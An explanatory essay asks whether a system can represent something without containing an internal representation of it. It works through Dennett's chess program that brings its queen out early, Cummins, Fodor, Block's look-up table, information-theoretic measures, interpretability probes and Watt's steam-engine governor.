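# Representing and Containing Representations: Must a System Have Internal Structures That Its Other Parts Read?

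## Two questions about representation, and the terms they need

A representation, as philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mostly use the word, is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, such as the layout of a maze or the number 7. Such states help explain what a system does. For example, a rat turns left because a pattern of activity in its brain stands for the place where the food is, and a calculator displays 12 because its circuits held a 7 and a 5. But people also say that a system represents something when they have only watched its behaviour and have no inner state in mind. Philosophers have long disputed whether a system can represent something in its behaviour without containing anything that stands for it. The dispute has practical consequences now that researchers look for representations inside artificial neural networks.

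In a 1988 commentary on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, M. P. Smith gave the example of a computer's arithmetic-logic unit, the circuit that adds, subtracts and compares. Engineers design the unit so that its outputs conform to the laws of arithmetic, and Smith allowed that it represents those laws in that sense. But no part of the running circuit stands for, say, the rule that a + b equals b + a. Similarly, a paper aeroplane flies in accordance with aerodynamics, but nothing in the folded paper represents aerodynamics. Smith also mentioned the sense in which a citizen has representation in Washington, which does not require anyone there to be a description of that citizen.

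We can ask whether a system represents some subject matter and, separately, whether it contains a representation of that subject matter. All four combinations of answers seem to occur.

| | Contains a representation of it | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
| **Represents it** | A cook working from a memorised recipe | An arithmetic unit and the laws of arithmetic |
| **Does not represent it** | A laptop holding a scanned street map that none of its programs ever opens | A falling stone and the law of free fall |

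The philosopher de Sousa (1991) uses the cook and the stone as opposite extremes in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* The stone's velocity fits the law at every instant, and if fitting a law were enough for knowing it, stones would know calculus. The cook can state the recipe, give reasons for its steps and apply it at will. The laptop's file has the streets as content because somebody scanned a map and could open it again. But the laptop's own behaviour does not depend on how the streets run, and would be the same if the scan showed another city.

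The arithmetic unit represents and the stone does not because the unit has a function, meaning something it is for. Design, learning or natural selection can give a thing its function. The unit would be faulty if it gave 11 for 7 + 5, but a stone cannot fall incorrectly. The paper aeroplane is harder to classify, since somebody folded it to fly and may have folded it badly. A reader who finds "represents" too generous a word for a circuit will classify the unit with the stone. That is a substantive position, which amounts to holding that a system can represent only if it contains a representation.

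Many cases resemble the arithmetic unit. To stay upright, a cyclist must steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of unbalance divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists conform to this rule, though hardly any of them could state it. De Sousa borrows the philosopher Robert Cummins's distinction between an analysis of a process and its cause. A recipe can describe exactly what a cook does even if it exists nowhere, in the cook's head or on paper. It then helps to explain the cooking, but it cannot cause the cook to go from one step to the next. Douglas Hofstadter gives another example, a computer that bogs down once about 35 people are using it. This limit is a real property of the machine, and adding memory would change it. But no memory cell holds the number, so no programmer can raise it to 60 by overwriting it.

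Philosophers call a representation explicit when a particular state has the content, as a written sentence does, and tacit when the information lies only in how the system works. A system cannot make everything explicit. De Sousa takes the proof from a fable by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts p, and accepts that if p then q, but will not conclude q until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the two together yield q. The tortoise can then demand another premise that permits the use of that one, and so on without end. Any machine that follows written rules must therefore also do some things only because of how it is built.

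### Vehicles, contents and errors

A thermometer wired to a heating switch illustrates the remaining terms. The height of the liquid in the tube is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. Its content is what it is about, and so what would make it correct, such as the room being at 20 degrees. The bulb and the liquid are the producer, whose job is to produce a particular height at each temperature. The switch is the consumer, or reader. It responds to the height, and it heats the room properly only if the height matches the temperature. Theories first developed for simple animal signals address how much of the content depends on the producer and how much on the consumer.

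Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, uses an adding device to distinguish vehicle from content. The device adds if someone can map its physical states onto numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m always causes it to enter the state for n + m. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. On this account, Smith's arithmetic unit contains representations of numbers but not of the laws that govern them, so whether a system contains a representation has to be asked about one content at a time. Egan adds that such mappings are easy to find. Being able to pair a system's states with numbers is therefore weak evidence that the states are about numbers, and most philosophers want some further relation between vehicle and content.

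Much of the argument over what that relation could be concerns error. Suppose the sun shines on the bulb and the column climbs to 30 while the room stays at 20. The column now misrepresents the room, because it has a content that does not fit the room's temperature. Tree rings, one of Egan's examples, carry information about a tree's age. But if an odd season produced two rings in a year, only a forester who counted the rings could be mistaken about the tree's age, not the tree itself. Egan quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom "the capacity to get things wrong" separates anything like meaning from mere indication.

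### What information measures

One state carries information about another when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Information theory puts a number on the reduction. Let X be a condition in the world and Y an internal state. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X: it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that a guesser with the best strategy needs in order to find X out. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after the guesser has seen Y. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, give the information that Y carries about X as the difference:

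I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Take a room that is equally likely to be occupied or empty, and a sensor with two states that matches the room's condition 90% of the time, whichever condition that is. Before looking at the sensor, the guesser needs one question, so H(X) is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are nine to one, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

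The sensor therefore carries about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gets the same figure for a communication channel that flips one binary digit in ten. The figure is this low, even though the sensor is nearly always right, because the guesser never learns which readings are wrong.

If we rewire the sensor so that it matches the room only 10% of the time, the two terms in the sum change places and the total stays at 0.469, so the sensor still carries 0.53 bits. The rewiring loses no information because anyone who knew about it could reverse the readings. The number of bits therefore doesn't distinguish a sensor that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

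Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X), as Latham and Roudi note. The state of the room carries 0.53 bits about the sensor, just as the sensor does about the room, but an occupied room does not represent a sensor reading. Because representation has a direction that mutual information lacks, representing must involve more than carrying information.

An obvious repair is to add causation, and say that effects represent their causes but causes don't represent their effects. The room then no longer counts as a representation. But tree rings still do, even though they can't be in error, and plans don't, because a plan comes before the thing it is a plan of. Smith's example raises a different problem for the measure. The laws of arithmetic never vary, so there is no uncertainty about them for a state to reduce. H(X) is zero, and nothing carries information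 about them in this sense. Yet a printed line reading "a + b = b + a" represents one of them.

### Three senses of the word

Most scientific talk of representation starts from information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, divides such talk into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. At this level, the activity of a neural network's middle layers represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. This permissive definition is useful because researchers can study a system without first deciding what a representation really is. If they have paired measurements of the world and the internal state, they can ask how much task-relevant information from the input survives into a given layer,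 and how much irrelevant detail the layer has discarded.

This usage does not allow for misrepresentation, as the rewired sensor suggests. Baker and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet the glasses do not change the amount of information. The usage also does not give each state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so on this usage it represents all three at once.

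Defining representation by information alone also makes it hard to explain what the later stages of vision are for. Latham and Roudi set out a theorem, the data processing inequality, by which no operation on a signal can add to the information it carries about its source. The brain can therefore only lose information by processing what the retina delivers. This problem disappears if a state counts as a representation only when its information is usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals and in a format that some later stage could use. Retinal signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled form, and extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Information can also be accessible without being relevant. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a very accessible form, but this would not help the rat find its way through. It could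 help if the rat meant to climb out.

To test for usable information, researchers usually train a simple decoder, often one that just takes a weighted sum of the measured activities, and see whether it can recover a chosen property. In AI research, such a decoder is called a probe. Researchers can use it to test where in a brain or network a property is available, and in what form, and the results can contradict their expectations. Choosing a task also makes it possible to count some representations as errors. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, then on a purely informational account it would correctly represent "face or outlet". If its task is to find other people, however, it represents a face and is wrong.

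The weak point is that the researcher picks both the task and the decoder. An encrypted file is in a usable format only for someone who has the key, and Baker and colleagues observe that, by the same reasoning, a retina might count as representing objects for its owner, whose brain can certainly decode it. A more serious problem is that a decoder can succeed on a state that affects nothing else in the system, as it would with the laptop's street map. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this gap between what can be decoded and what the system uses one of their principles for studying artificial networks, citing evidence that models encode linguistic properties they do not need for the task they were trained on.

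In the strictest usage, a state counts as a representation only if the system actually uses it. The main evidence of use comes from interventions, in which researchers change the state and observe what changes downstream. Baker and colleagues give the example of the fusiform face area, a patch of human cortex. Electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images, and damage there impairs their recognition of faces but spares other visual abilities. Researchers can use such results to say how a system does work, whereas decoding shows only how it could work. They can also trace a particular mistake to its source. If a hand closes on empty air, for example, some state probably had the effects that a solid object within reach would have had.

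Baker and colleagues say that the user of a state is whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question, such as a mouse finding its way home or one brain area taking over from another. This is their answer to the worry that use requires somebody inside the system. The user can also be outside the system, and the state's content can change with the user. For example, a login system could use a person's brain waves as a signature, regardless of what they represented in the brain that produced them.

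Requiring that a representation be used also creates problems. Almost any damage changes behaviour, and a stroke can do so without affecting anything that has the relevant content. Hu and colleagues describe a song region in the zebra finch brain. Silencing it briefly disrupts singing at once, while destroying it causes deficits from which the birds recover. The sudden silence disrupts circuits further along, so its effect exaggerates what the region contributes. The requirement also excludes states that will be used only later. Someone who has learned a foreign phrase by sound alone cannot yet use its meaning, but the stored pattern may well matter once that person starts to learn the language.

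Baker and colleagues do not rank the three usages, and they found that researchers move between them. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some visitors to their poster said they think of representation in terms of use but publish using a weaker sense, and nobody reported the reverse. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) respond to the same loose usage in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They distinguish four relations among features of the world, neural responses and their downstream effects, and leave aside the philosophical question of what a representation is.

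All three usages apply to internal states, so they bear on whether a system contains a representation. None of them covers Smith's arithmetic unit, which conforms to laws that no state in it stands for. Baker and colleagues concede that something is missing here. They suggest that saying a person can represent the meaning of "unicorn" may describe an ability that still needs explaining, and that an inner representation is only one possible explanation.

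## A chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early"

Chess teachers tell beginners not to bring the queen out early. It is the strongest piece, so the opponent can attack it with weaker ones and gain a move each time it has to retreat. In the 1970s Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent who accepted it could usually expect to chase the program's queen around the board. But Dennett points out in *Brainstorms* (1978) that the rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, and none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

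Dennett told the story in a review of Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner code, and that believing something means having an inner sentence with that content that plays the right part in the computation. Philosophers call this view representationalism about belief. If it is correct and the designer's remark was literally true, the program should have contained a sentence about the queen.

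Dennett had other cases against Fodor. Most people believe that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though the thought has probably never occurred to them. Their brains probably didn't work this out in childhood and store it. Dennett also imagines that engineers build a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes copy those of a woman called Mary. They then build another robot, Sally, with an equivalent program that computes its answers differently. Sally's delays and mistakes may differ from Mary's. But if attributing Mary's beliefs to Ruth lets us predict what Ruth will do, attributing them to Sally works just as well, so Dennett concludes that Sally has the beliefs too.

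The reasoning depends on what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from the design of its program. Neither is practical during a game, so the player assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. His position is a form of interpretationism, the view that to believe something is to behave in ways best explained and predicted by attributing that belief. This view implies that a system can represent something without containing a representation of it.

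Dennett allowed that brains may contain representations and that thinking may turn out to require them. "If our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think," he wrote. He objected that Fodor inferred the structure of inner states from the sentences we use to describe beliefs. Suppose a hamster's choices fit Bayesian decision theory, which prescribes how to weigh probabilities and payoffs. We would use formulas to predict its choices, but it would not follow that anything in the hamster corresponds one-to-one with those formulas.

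### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett's 1982 paper "Styles of Mental Representation" distinguished three ways a system can have information. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes the definition of the explicit kind, which requires a physically structured object, such as a string of symbols, in the functionally relevant place, and some mechanism in the system for reading it. A chess program's record of where the pieces stand meets this definition, but the scanned street map on the laptop does not, because none of the laptop's programs reads it.

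Information is implicit, in Dennett's usage, if it follows logically from what is explicit. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if nobody has ever asked. This category is so broad that a student who has memorised the axioms of geometry implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including those no one has yet proved. Chandler also doubts that implicit information explains anything. Dennett imagined four people who know about a murder in Trafalgar Square from different sources. The facts they have stored differ but all imply some further proposition about the murder, and all four would answer a question about that proposition in the same way. Chandler replies that they would do so only because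 each can work out the answer when asked, and at that point it is explicit.

Tacit representation is the kind relevant to the chess program's tendency to get its queen out early. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which conforms to arithmetic as Smith's arithmetic unit does. It explicitly represents its numerical inputs and outputs and some intermediate results. But it does not look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4 or store premises that imply one.

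Spitzer argues that tacit representation is really representation, using Dretske's test, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The calculator's circuitry has a suitable function, because engineers designed it to do arithmetic. It is less clear whether the circuitry carries information. In the statistical sense, it carries none about the laws of arithmetic, because these never vary. Spitzer relies instead on the everyday sense in which a swimmer who can do a flip-turn has information about how to do one. That seems a fair description of the swimmer, but any skill involves information in this sense, so the condition is rather easy to meet. Spitzer also grants that the system does not use a tacit representation in the way it uses an explicit one. The circuitry gives the calculator its ability, but no part of the calculator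 reads it. Anyone who thinks that a representation needs a reader will therefore say that the calculator at most represents arithmetic, without containing a representation of it.

### Cummins on inexplicit information

Robert Cummins thought that Dennett had conflated several different things. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), Cummins imagines a program called CHESS and asks how the designer's remark could come to apply to it.

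Cummins finds one possibility boring. CHESS might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, sets the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, CHESS will usually create the goal "deploy the queen" early. The programmer never wrote that goal down, but it exists as an explicit representation while the program runs. Cummins therefore insists that we look for representations in the running system as well as in the text of its program. He is more interested in cases where no such goal ever appears, and he describes three.

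Programmers routinely leave some information implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins's example is a program that finds faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If it is checking the capacitors, the power supply must have passed. The program doesn't need to store this result in memory, because it could not have reached this step otherwise.

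CHESS could bring out its queen in a similar way. Suppose it tries its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and plays the first move that scores above some threshold. The programmer meant this to hold the queen back until the program needed it. But the programmer designed the scoring routine for the middle and end of the game, so it rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. Say the threshold is 5 points, and that in a typical early position the best pawn move scores 2, the best knight move 3 and the best queen move 6. CHESS rejects the pawn and knight moves, reaches the queen and plays it. In effect, it has assumed that only a queen move is good enough, although it has no goal of getting its queen out early.

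Control-implicit information is closer to ordinary representation than the arithmetic implicit in the calculator. A computer has a physical state that determines which step comes next. In the fault-finder, that state varies with the condition of the power supply, and the later steps give sound results only if the supply is working. If the supply fails a moment after the check, the program continues on a false assumption. So the state could serve as a vehicle, and the later steps depend on its being right, even though no symbol means "the power supply is fine". Information can therefore be in an internal state without being written down anywhere, as it clearly is in the fault-finder.

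Information can also be implicit in the domain, the surroundings in which a system works. Cummins imagines giving a friend directions to his house made up entirely of left and right turns, intersections to count and a blue Chevy station wagon to look for. The directions specify where he lives, and a friend who follows them and ends up at the bus depot can fairly complain of false information. But nobody could work out the location from the directions alone, because the information is also in the layout of the town. Given two such sets of directions, a reader would have to follow them through the streets or on a map to tell whether they led to the same house.

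In the corresponding version of CHESS, the program has poor tactics for seizing the centre of the board. When good opponents frustrate these tactics, only the queen can protect the knights. Nothing in the tactics concerns the queen, and Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of bringing it out, it is the opponent. The flaw is still in CHESS, just as an error in directions is still in the directions, even though whether they are wrong depends on the layout of the town.

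The remaining possibility is that CHESS follows a rule about the queen. Cummins approaches it through FIXIT, an imaginary program that diagnoses broken appliances. A novice who wants to start a dead toaster may reason from the belief that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and conclude that the plug needs checking. An expert skips the reasoning and follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in." The expert is faster and makes different kinds of mistakes. FIXIT could store the expert's rule in memory, where it can look it up, or the rule could be an instruction in the program that FIXIT executes.

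Even if CHESS executes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins says that it doesn't believe it should. The programmer believed that, and CHESS merely behaves as though it did. A rubber band also conforms to a rule, "if pulled, stretch", without representing it. CHESS represents the position of the pieces and can use that representation as a premise in working out a move, but it cannot use the instruction this way. If CHESS believed that the queen should come out early, it could use the belief to predict what a similar opponent would do, or drop it after a run of defeats, but it can do neither by merely executing the instruction.

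The instruction is written in a file on the computer's disk, but Cummins replies to this objection that CHESS does not read the file. The interpreter, a separate program that runs CHESS, reads it. The text is a representation for the interpreter, and if an engineer built CHESS directly into circuitry, there would be no text, though the moves would be the same. Other instructions do produce something for CHESS to read. When it executes "if the opponent has moved, update the current position", it stores a record of the board for later use.

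An opponent would have the same complaint about all four versions of CHESS, but a programmer would have to cure them differently:

| Why the queen comes out | Does any state of CHESS mean "deploy the queen"? | What would keep it at home |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS sets itself the goal | Yes | Deleting the goal when it appears |
| Weaker pieces' moves score too low | No | Raising the scores of early pawn and knight moves |
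| Good opponents force it out | No | Playing weaker opponents |
| CHESS executes an instruction | No | Rewriting the instruction |

The designer's description therefore leaves out a good deal about the program's behaviour as well as its machinery. Against weak opponents, the version with poor centre tactics would keep its queen at home, contrary to the prediction. Interpretationists can accept this, since they count what a system would do in other circumstances as part of its behaviour. They would then have to qualify the belief to fit each version. For the low-scores version, the best fit is something like "only an aggressive move is good enough", which is much closer to what the program computes.

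Chandler proposes that we treat the queen case as a tacit desire. On this account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to produce that outcome and no internal state whose function is to represent it. This fits Chandler's example of a fungus that grows loops to strangle passing roundworms, but not CHESS as Cummins describes it. Unless someone wrote an instruction to get the queen out early, early deployment is a side effect that the programmer did not intend and may not have noticed. Unlike the calculator, whose circuits are there to get sums right, versions without that instruction contain nothing that is there to get the queen out early, so on Chandler's account they have no such desire.

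### Fodor's reply

Fodor replied in 1987, accepting that the program contained no representation of the queen policy but denying that this mattered. His theory required an inner sentence only for each belief that is an episode in a mental process, meaning a thought that occurs and causes another thought or an action, and not for every belief that people casually attribute. Chandler quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation."

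On this view, the rules by which thoughts give rise to one another can be explicit, wired into the hardware, or a by-product of other rules. Lewis Carroll's tortoise shows that some of them have to be wired in. The things the rules operate on must be explicit, which for a chess program means actual and possible positions. A rule is explicit if consulting it is a step in the machine's operation. Fodor assumed that the program Dennett heard about didn't consult a rule about getting its queen out early, so the thought "better get the queen out" never occurred in that machine and never caused a move.

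The reply also explains why planets do not represent Kepler's laws, any more than the falling stone represents the law of free fall. Fodor required evidence that a state with the rule as its content helps cause the system's behaviour, and no such state helps cause the planets' motion.

Fodor discarded the counterexamples to his theory and compared this to chemistry. A sample from a dirty river isn't evidence against the claim that water is H₂O, because chemists have independent grounds for calling the sample impure. Fodor's grounds came from his account of mental processes as chains of inner representations. Discarding the counterexamples is reasonable if psychology supports that account, even though it may look like a way to protect his theory. But it also means that the queen example can't count as evidence for the theory.

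A harder case for Fodor comes from Dretske, whom Chandler discusses. A hungry rat has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes, because food follows. The rat has one internal state that indicates the light and another that indicates hunger, but it seems to have no state that means "pressing the lever brings food". Learning has connected the other two states to the movement, and that connection is enough to make the rat press. Yet "it believes that pressing brings food" is an ordinary explanation of why the rat presses, and Dretske calls the belief tacit. Fodor could say that the connection is a rule and so need not be explicit, but its content looks like a fact about the world, and he expected facts of that sort to be explicitly represented.

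FIXIT raises the same difficulty. The connection between plugs and dead toasters can be a premise that one system reasons from or an instruction that another executes, so Fodor's distinction between rules and the things they operate on doesn't divide contents into two groups. We have to find out how each system works, and the answer may differ for a novice and an expert who behave much alike. Fodor would presumably have welcomed the demand for evidence, but many beliefs we cite every day could turn out to be instructions built into the system rather than premises it reasons from.

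Fodor seems to be right about what causes the queen's moves, and Dennett about predicting them. In the low-scores version, a comparison of scores causes the queen to move, and "it thinks it should get its queen out early" describes no additional event. But that description can still explain why the program keeps losing to strong players, much as the 35-user limit explains why Hofstadter's computer is slow today.

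### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine to show that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. His target is the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block first improves the idea. Judges can be gullible, so he replaces the judge's verdict with a capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still has this capacity, so some standard objections to behaviourism no longer apply.

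Block's machine can converse sensibly for an hour at a time. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the set of all possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers records every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the user answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it displays is the programmers'.

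Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays superb chess, but we can learn nothing about his own ability from it. Block claims only that some ways of producing good behaviour rule out intelligence. He imagines Martians whose thinking follows quite different principles from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Turing Test*, people often present this thought experiment, nicknamed Blockhead, as a knockdown objection.

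The most common interpretationist reply is that such a machine would be too large to build. Suppose a user types 20 remarks in the hour and has 10,000 sensible options each time. Even with one reply per remark, the programmers would need 10,000²⁰ conversations, or 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that does converse well for an hour must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations, so good conversation remains excellent evidence of rich inner processing. This is convincing as a point about evidence, but interpretationists who make it concede most of Block's point. They are treating behaviour as a sign of the right processes, when their view was supposed to make the processes irrelevant.

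Another reply appeals to what Dennett calls real patterns. A pattern is real, roughly, if it allows a description of the data that is much shorter than a full list but still good enough for prediction. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett 1992) illustrates the idea with a fable. Scientists study two boxes joined by a wire. One button on box A always turns on a red light in box B, and another always turns on a green one, though the string of digits sent along the wire is different each time. When the scientists feed in their own strings, they almost always get an amber light. They can follow every step inside the boxes, yet they can't tell by looking at a string which light it will produce. The strings encode sentences. One button sends truths and the other sends falsehoods, and box B checks them against its own store of facts.

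The fable shows that a regularity can be real even if no one can see it without interpreting the strings. It helps less with the queen, because both boxes are full of explicit representations. The real-patterns test is also awkward for an interpretationist when applied to Block's machine, because "It answers as Aunt Bertha would" is vastly shorter than a list of 10⁸⁰ conversations and predicts the replies very well. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs, or can say that the pattern belongs to the programmers who put it there. The second answer is surely more plausible, but it makes the origin of the behaviour matter, which is Block's own conclusion.

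Interpretationists can also point to counterfactuals, meaning what the machine would do if things went differently. Block's machine has replies stored for many of these cases. If a user mentions her name in the fifth minute and asks for it in the fiftieth, the machine answers correctly, because every recorded conversation includes its own beginning. But it has no reply stored for the sixty-first minute, while Aunt Bertha could talk all afternoon. Block answers, correctly, that programmers could build a machine for a test of any length fixed in advance, but each of those machines would still run out of replies, and a person's conversation has no built-in end. Nor could the machine discuss this morning's news. Block says that it could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. An interpretationist who counts open-ended learning as part of the relevant behaviour can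 thus deny that the machine behaves as a person does. This position is defensible, though it relies on behaviour that the test could not observe.

Block's table contains many explicit sentences, and a mechanism reads them. So if the machine lacks beliefs, the reason can't be a shortage of stored sentences. The machine lacks any single state that affects its answers on many topics. Suppose Aunt Bertha believes that her sister lives in Leeds. If she changed her mind, her answers about Christmas plans, train fares and the weather up north would change too. To make the same change in the table, a programmer would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries. So Block's example doesn't support the view that explicit sentences are sufficient for belief. It suggests that the organisation of the states matters, and Dennett and Fodor might both agree on that.

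### Learning from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski's recent *Representationalism and Rationality* tries to argue from the behaviour of rational agents to inner vehicles without assuming Fodor's inner code. It begins with cases in which a rational agent fails. Alice waits at a bus stop that is just a pole, with no timetable, because she remembers that the direct bus to her university comes at 9:05. The company cancelled the service yesterday, so waiting won't get her there, but she isn't being irrational. They argue that an agent who is rational, and who represents the situation well enough, picks means that are likely to work. Alice has picked means that won't work, so, since she is rational, she must have misrepresented the situation. The same goes for a dog that digs in the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away.

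An interpretationist can agree so far and attribute a false belief to Alice. Bielecka and Miłkowski object that the intentional stance has trouble with unintended errors, because it starts by attributing the true beliefs that a rational agent ought to have. They cite Dennett's admission that cognitive mistakes leave a gap in the account. This objection seems hasty in Alice's case. Given what she remembers, she ought to believe that the bus is coming, so the stance predicts her waiting quite well. The objection is stronger for slips that don't follow from the agent's evidence, such as misreading a digit.

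The second half of the argument is about parts of a person. People can adjust their actions, for example by holding back a movement, in response to signals that experimenters have masked from their awareness. Suppose that Bob fails at such a task, improves with practice and can't say why. He had no belief about the signal, so a false belief can't explain his early failures. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that some mechanism in him misrepresented the situation and then corrected itself. To do that, the mechanism must have a vehicle whose accuracy affects what Bob does.

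The argument has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. It assumes that the mind is computational, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks talk of learning and rationality is itself only a useful way of speaking. A system can also learn from error without having a vehicle with the relevant content. If CHESS lowers the weight it gives to aggression after every defeat, it will soon keep its queen at home. It has learned from its mistakes by changing a number in its scoring routine, but it never had a state that meant "get the queen out early", and it has none now that means the opposite.

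Bielecka and Miłkowski have a stricter standard that would exclude this case. They require a later process to track whether the state is accurate, for instance by comparing independent sources. A system that only reduces a discrepancy need not be sensitive to content at all, and they warn that machine learning does not by itself make a data structure into a representation. CHESS could meet their standard for the position of the pieces. Suppose it plays on a wooden board, watches through a camera and also keeps a record of the moves. If the camera shows a bishop on a square where the record has none, CHESS can look again and correct whichever is wrong. It could therefore misrepresent where a bishop stands and detect the error, while its tendency to move the queen early would remain only a habit.

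## The steam-engine governor and robots without world models

A chess program works in separate steps and stores symbols as it goes, so people can search it for a symbol that means "get the queen out early". In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that cognitive scientists had been comparing minds with the wrong kind of machine, and he proposed the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in the 1780s as a better comparison. The governor's job seems to require measurement and calculation, but van Gelder held that it contains no representations.

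A steam engine that drives a factory slows down when workers connect another machine to it and speeds up when they disconnect one. The governor keeps the speed nearly constant by adjusting the valve that lets steam in. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle from which two hinged arms hang, each with a heavy metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows down. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

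Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve, turns it, and starts again. Such a device would have separate parts for these tasks, and the parts would pass one another symbols for speeds and pressures. In Watt's governor, the engine is always moving the arms and the arms are always moving the valve, without any such steps.

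Van Gelder described the arms with this equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is its rate of change (the angular velocity), and θ″ is the angular acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so the spindle turns at nω. The acceleration due to gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and the friction in the hinges is r. Rotation throws the arms outwards (the first term), gravity pulls them back (the second), and friction resists their movement in either direction (the third).

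If the engine runs at a constant speed for long enough, the arms stop moving up or down. Then θ′ and θ″ are both zero, so the first two terms must be equal, which gives

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

With arms 0.3 metres long and a spindle speed of 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81 / (0.3 × 49), or 0.667, and the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second, cos θ is 0.511 and they settle at about 59 degrees. When the engine runs steadily, someone who could see only the arms could work out its speed. They couldn't do this below about 5.7 radians per second, because the arms hang straight down at all those speeds.

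The arm angle also stops matching the spindle speed while the speed is changing. Suppose a worker disconnects a loom and the spindle jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second while the arms are still at 48 degrees, the steady angle for 7. By the equation, the arms accelerate outwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared. If the speed stayed at 8 and there were little friction, they would reach 59 degrees, the steady angle for 8, in roughly a quarter of a second, swing past it and come back. But the speed does not stay at 8, because the valve starts to close as soon as the arms start to rise.

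Van Gelder thought it misleading, though natural, to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. He saw no use for representations in explaining the governor, since standard explanations never mention them. He also argued that correlation is not enough for representation, and that angle and speed properly correlate only when the engine runs steadily, because the arms lag behind changes in speed. His main argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another.

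Van Gelder did not think that a governor has a mind, or that this example settles how minds work. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he treated it as an open empirical hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, whose states change over time in ways that equations can describe. He and Robert Port also allowed that some dynamical systems contain representations.

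### The arms as a stand-in for speed

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel argues that Watt included the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot directly open or close a valve. The arms turn the speed into a height, which the linkage can use. So the arm angle is a vehicle, the engine's speed is its content and the valve is the consumer. Bechtel suspects that nobody mentions representation because the machine is so simple that most people see the connection at once. But anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled beginner would first point out how the arms register the speed.

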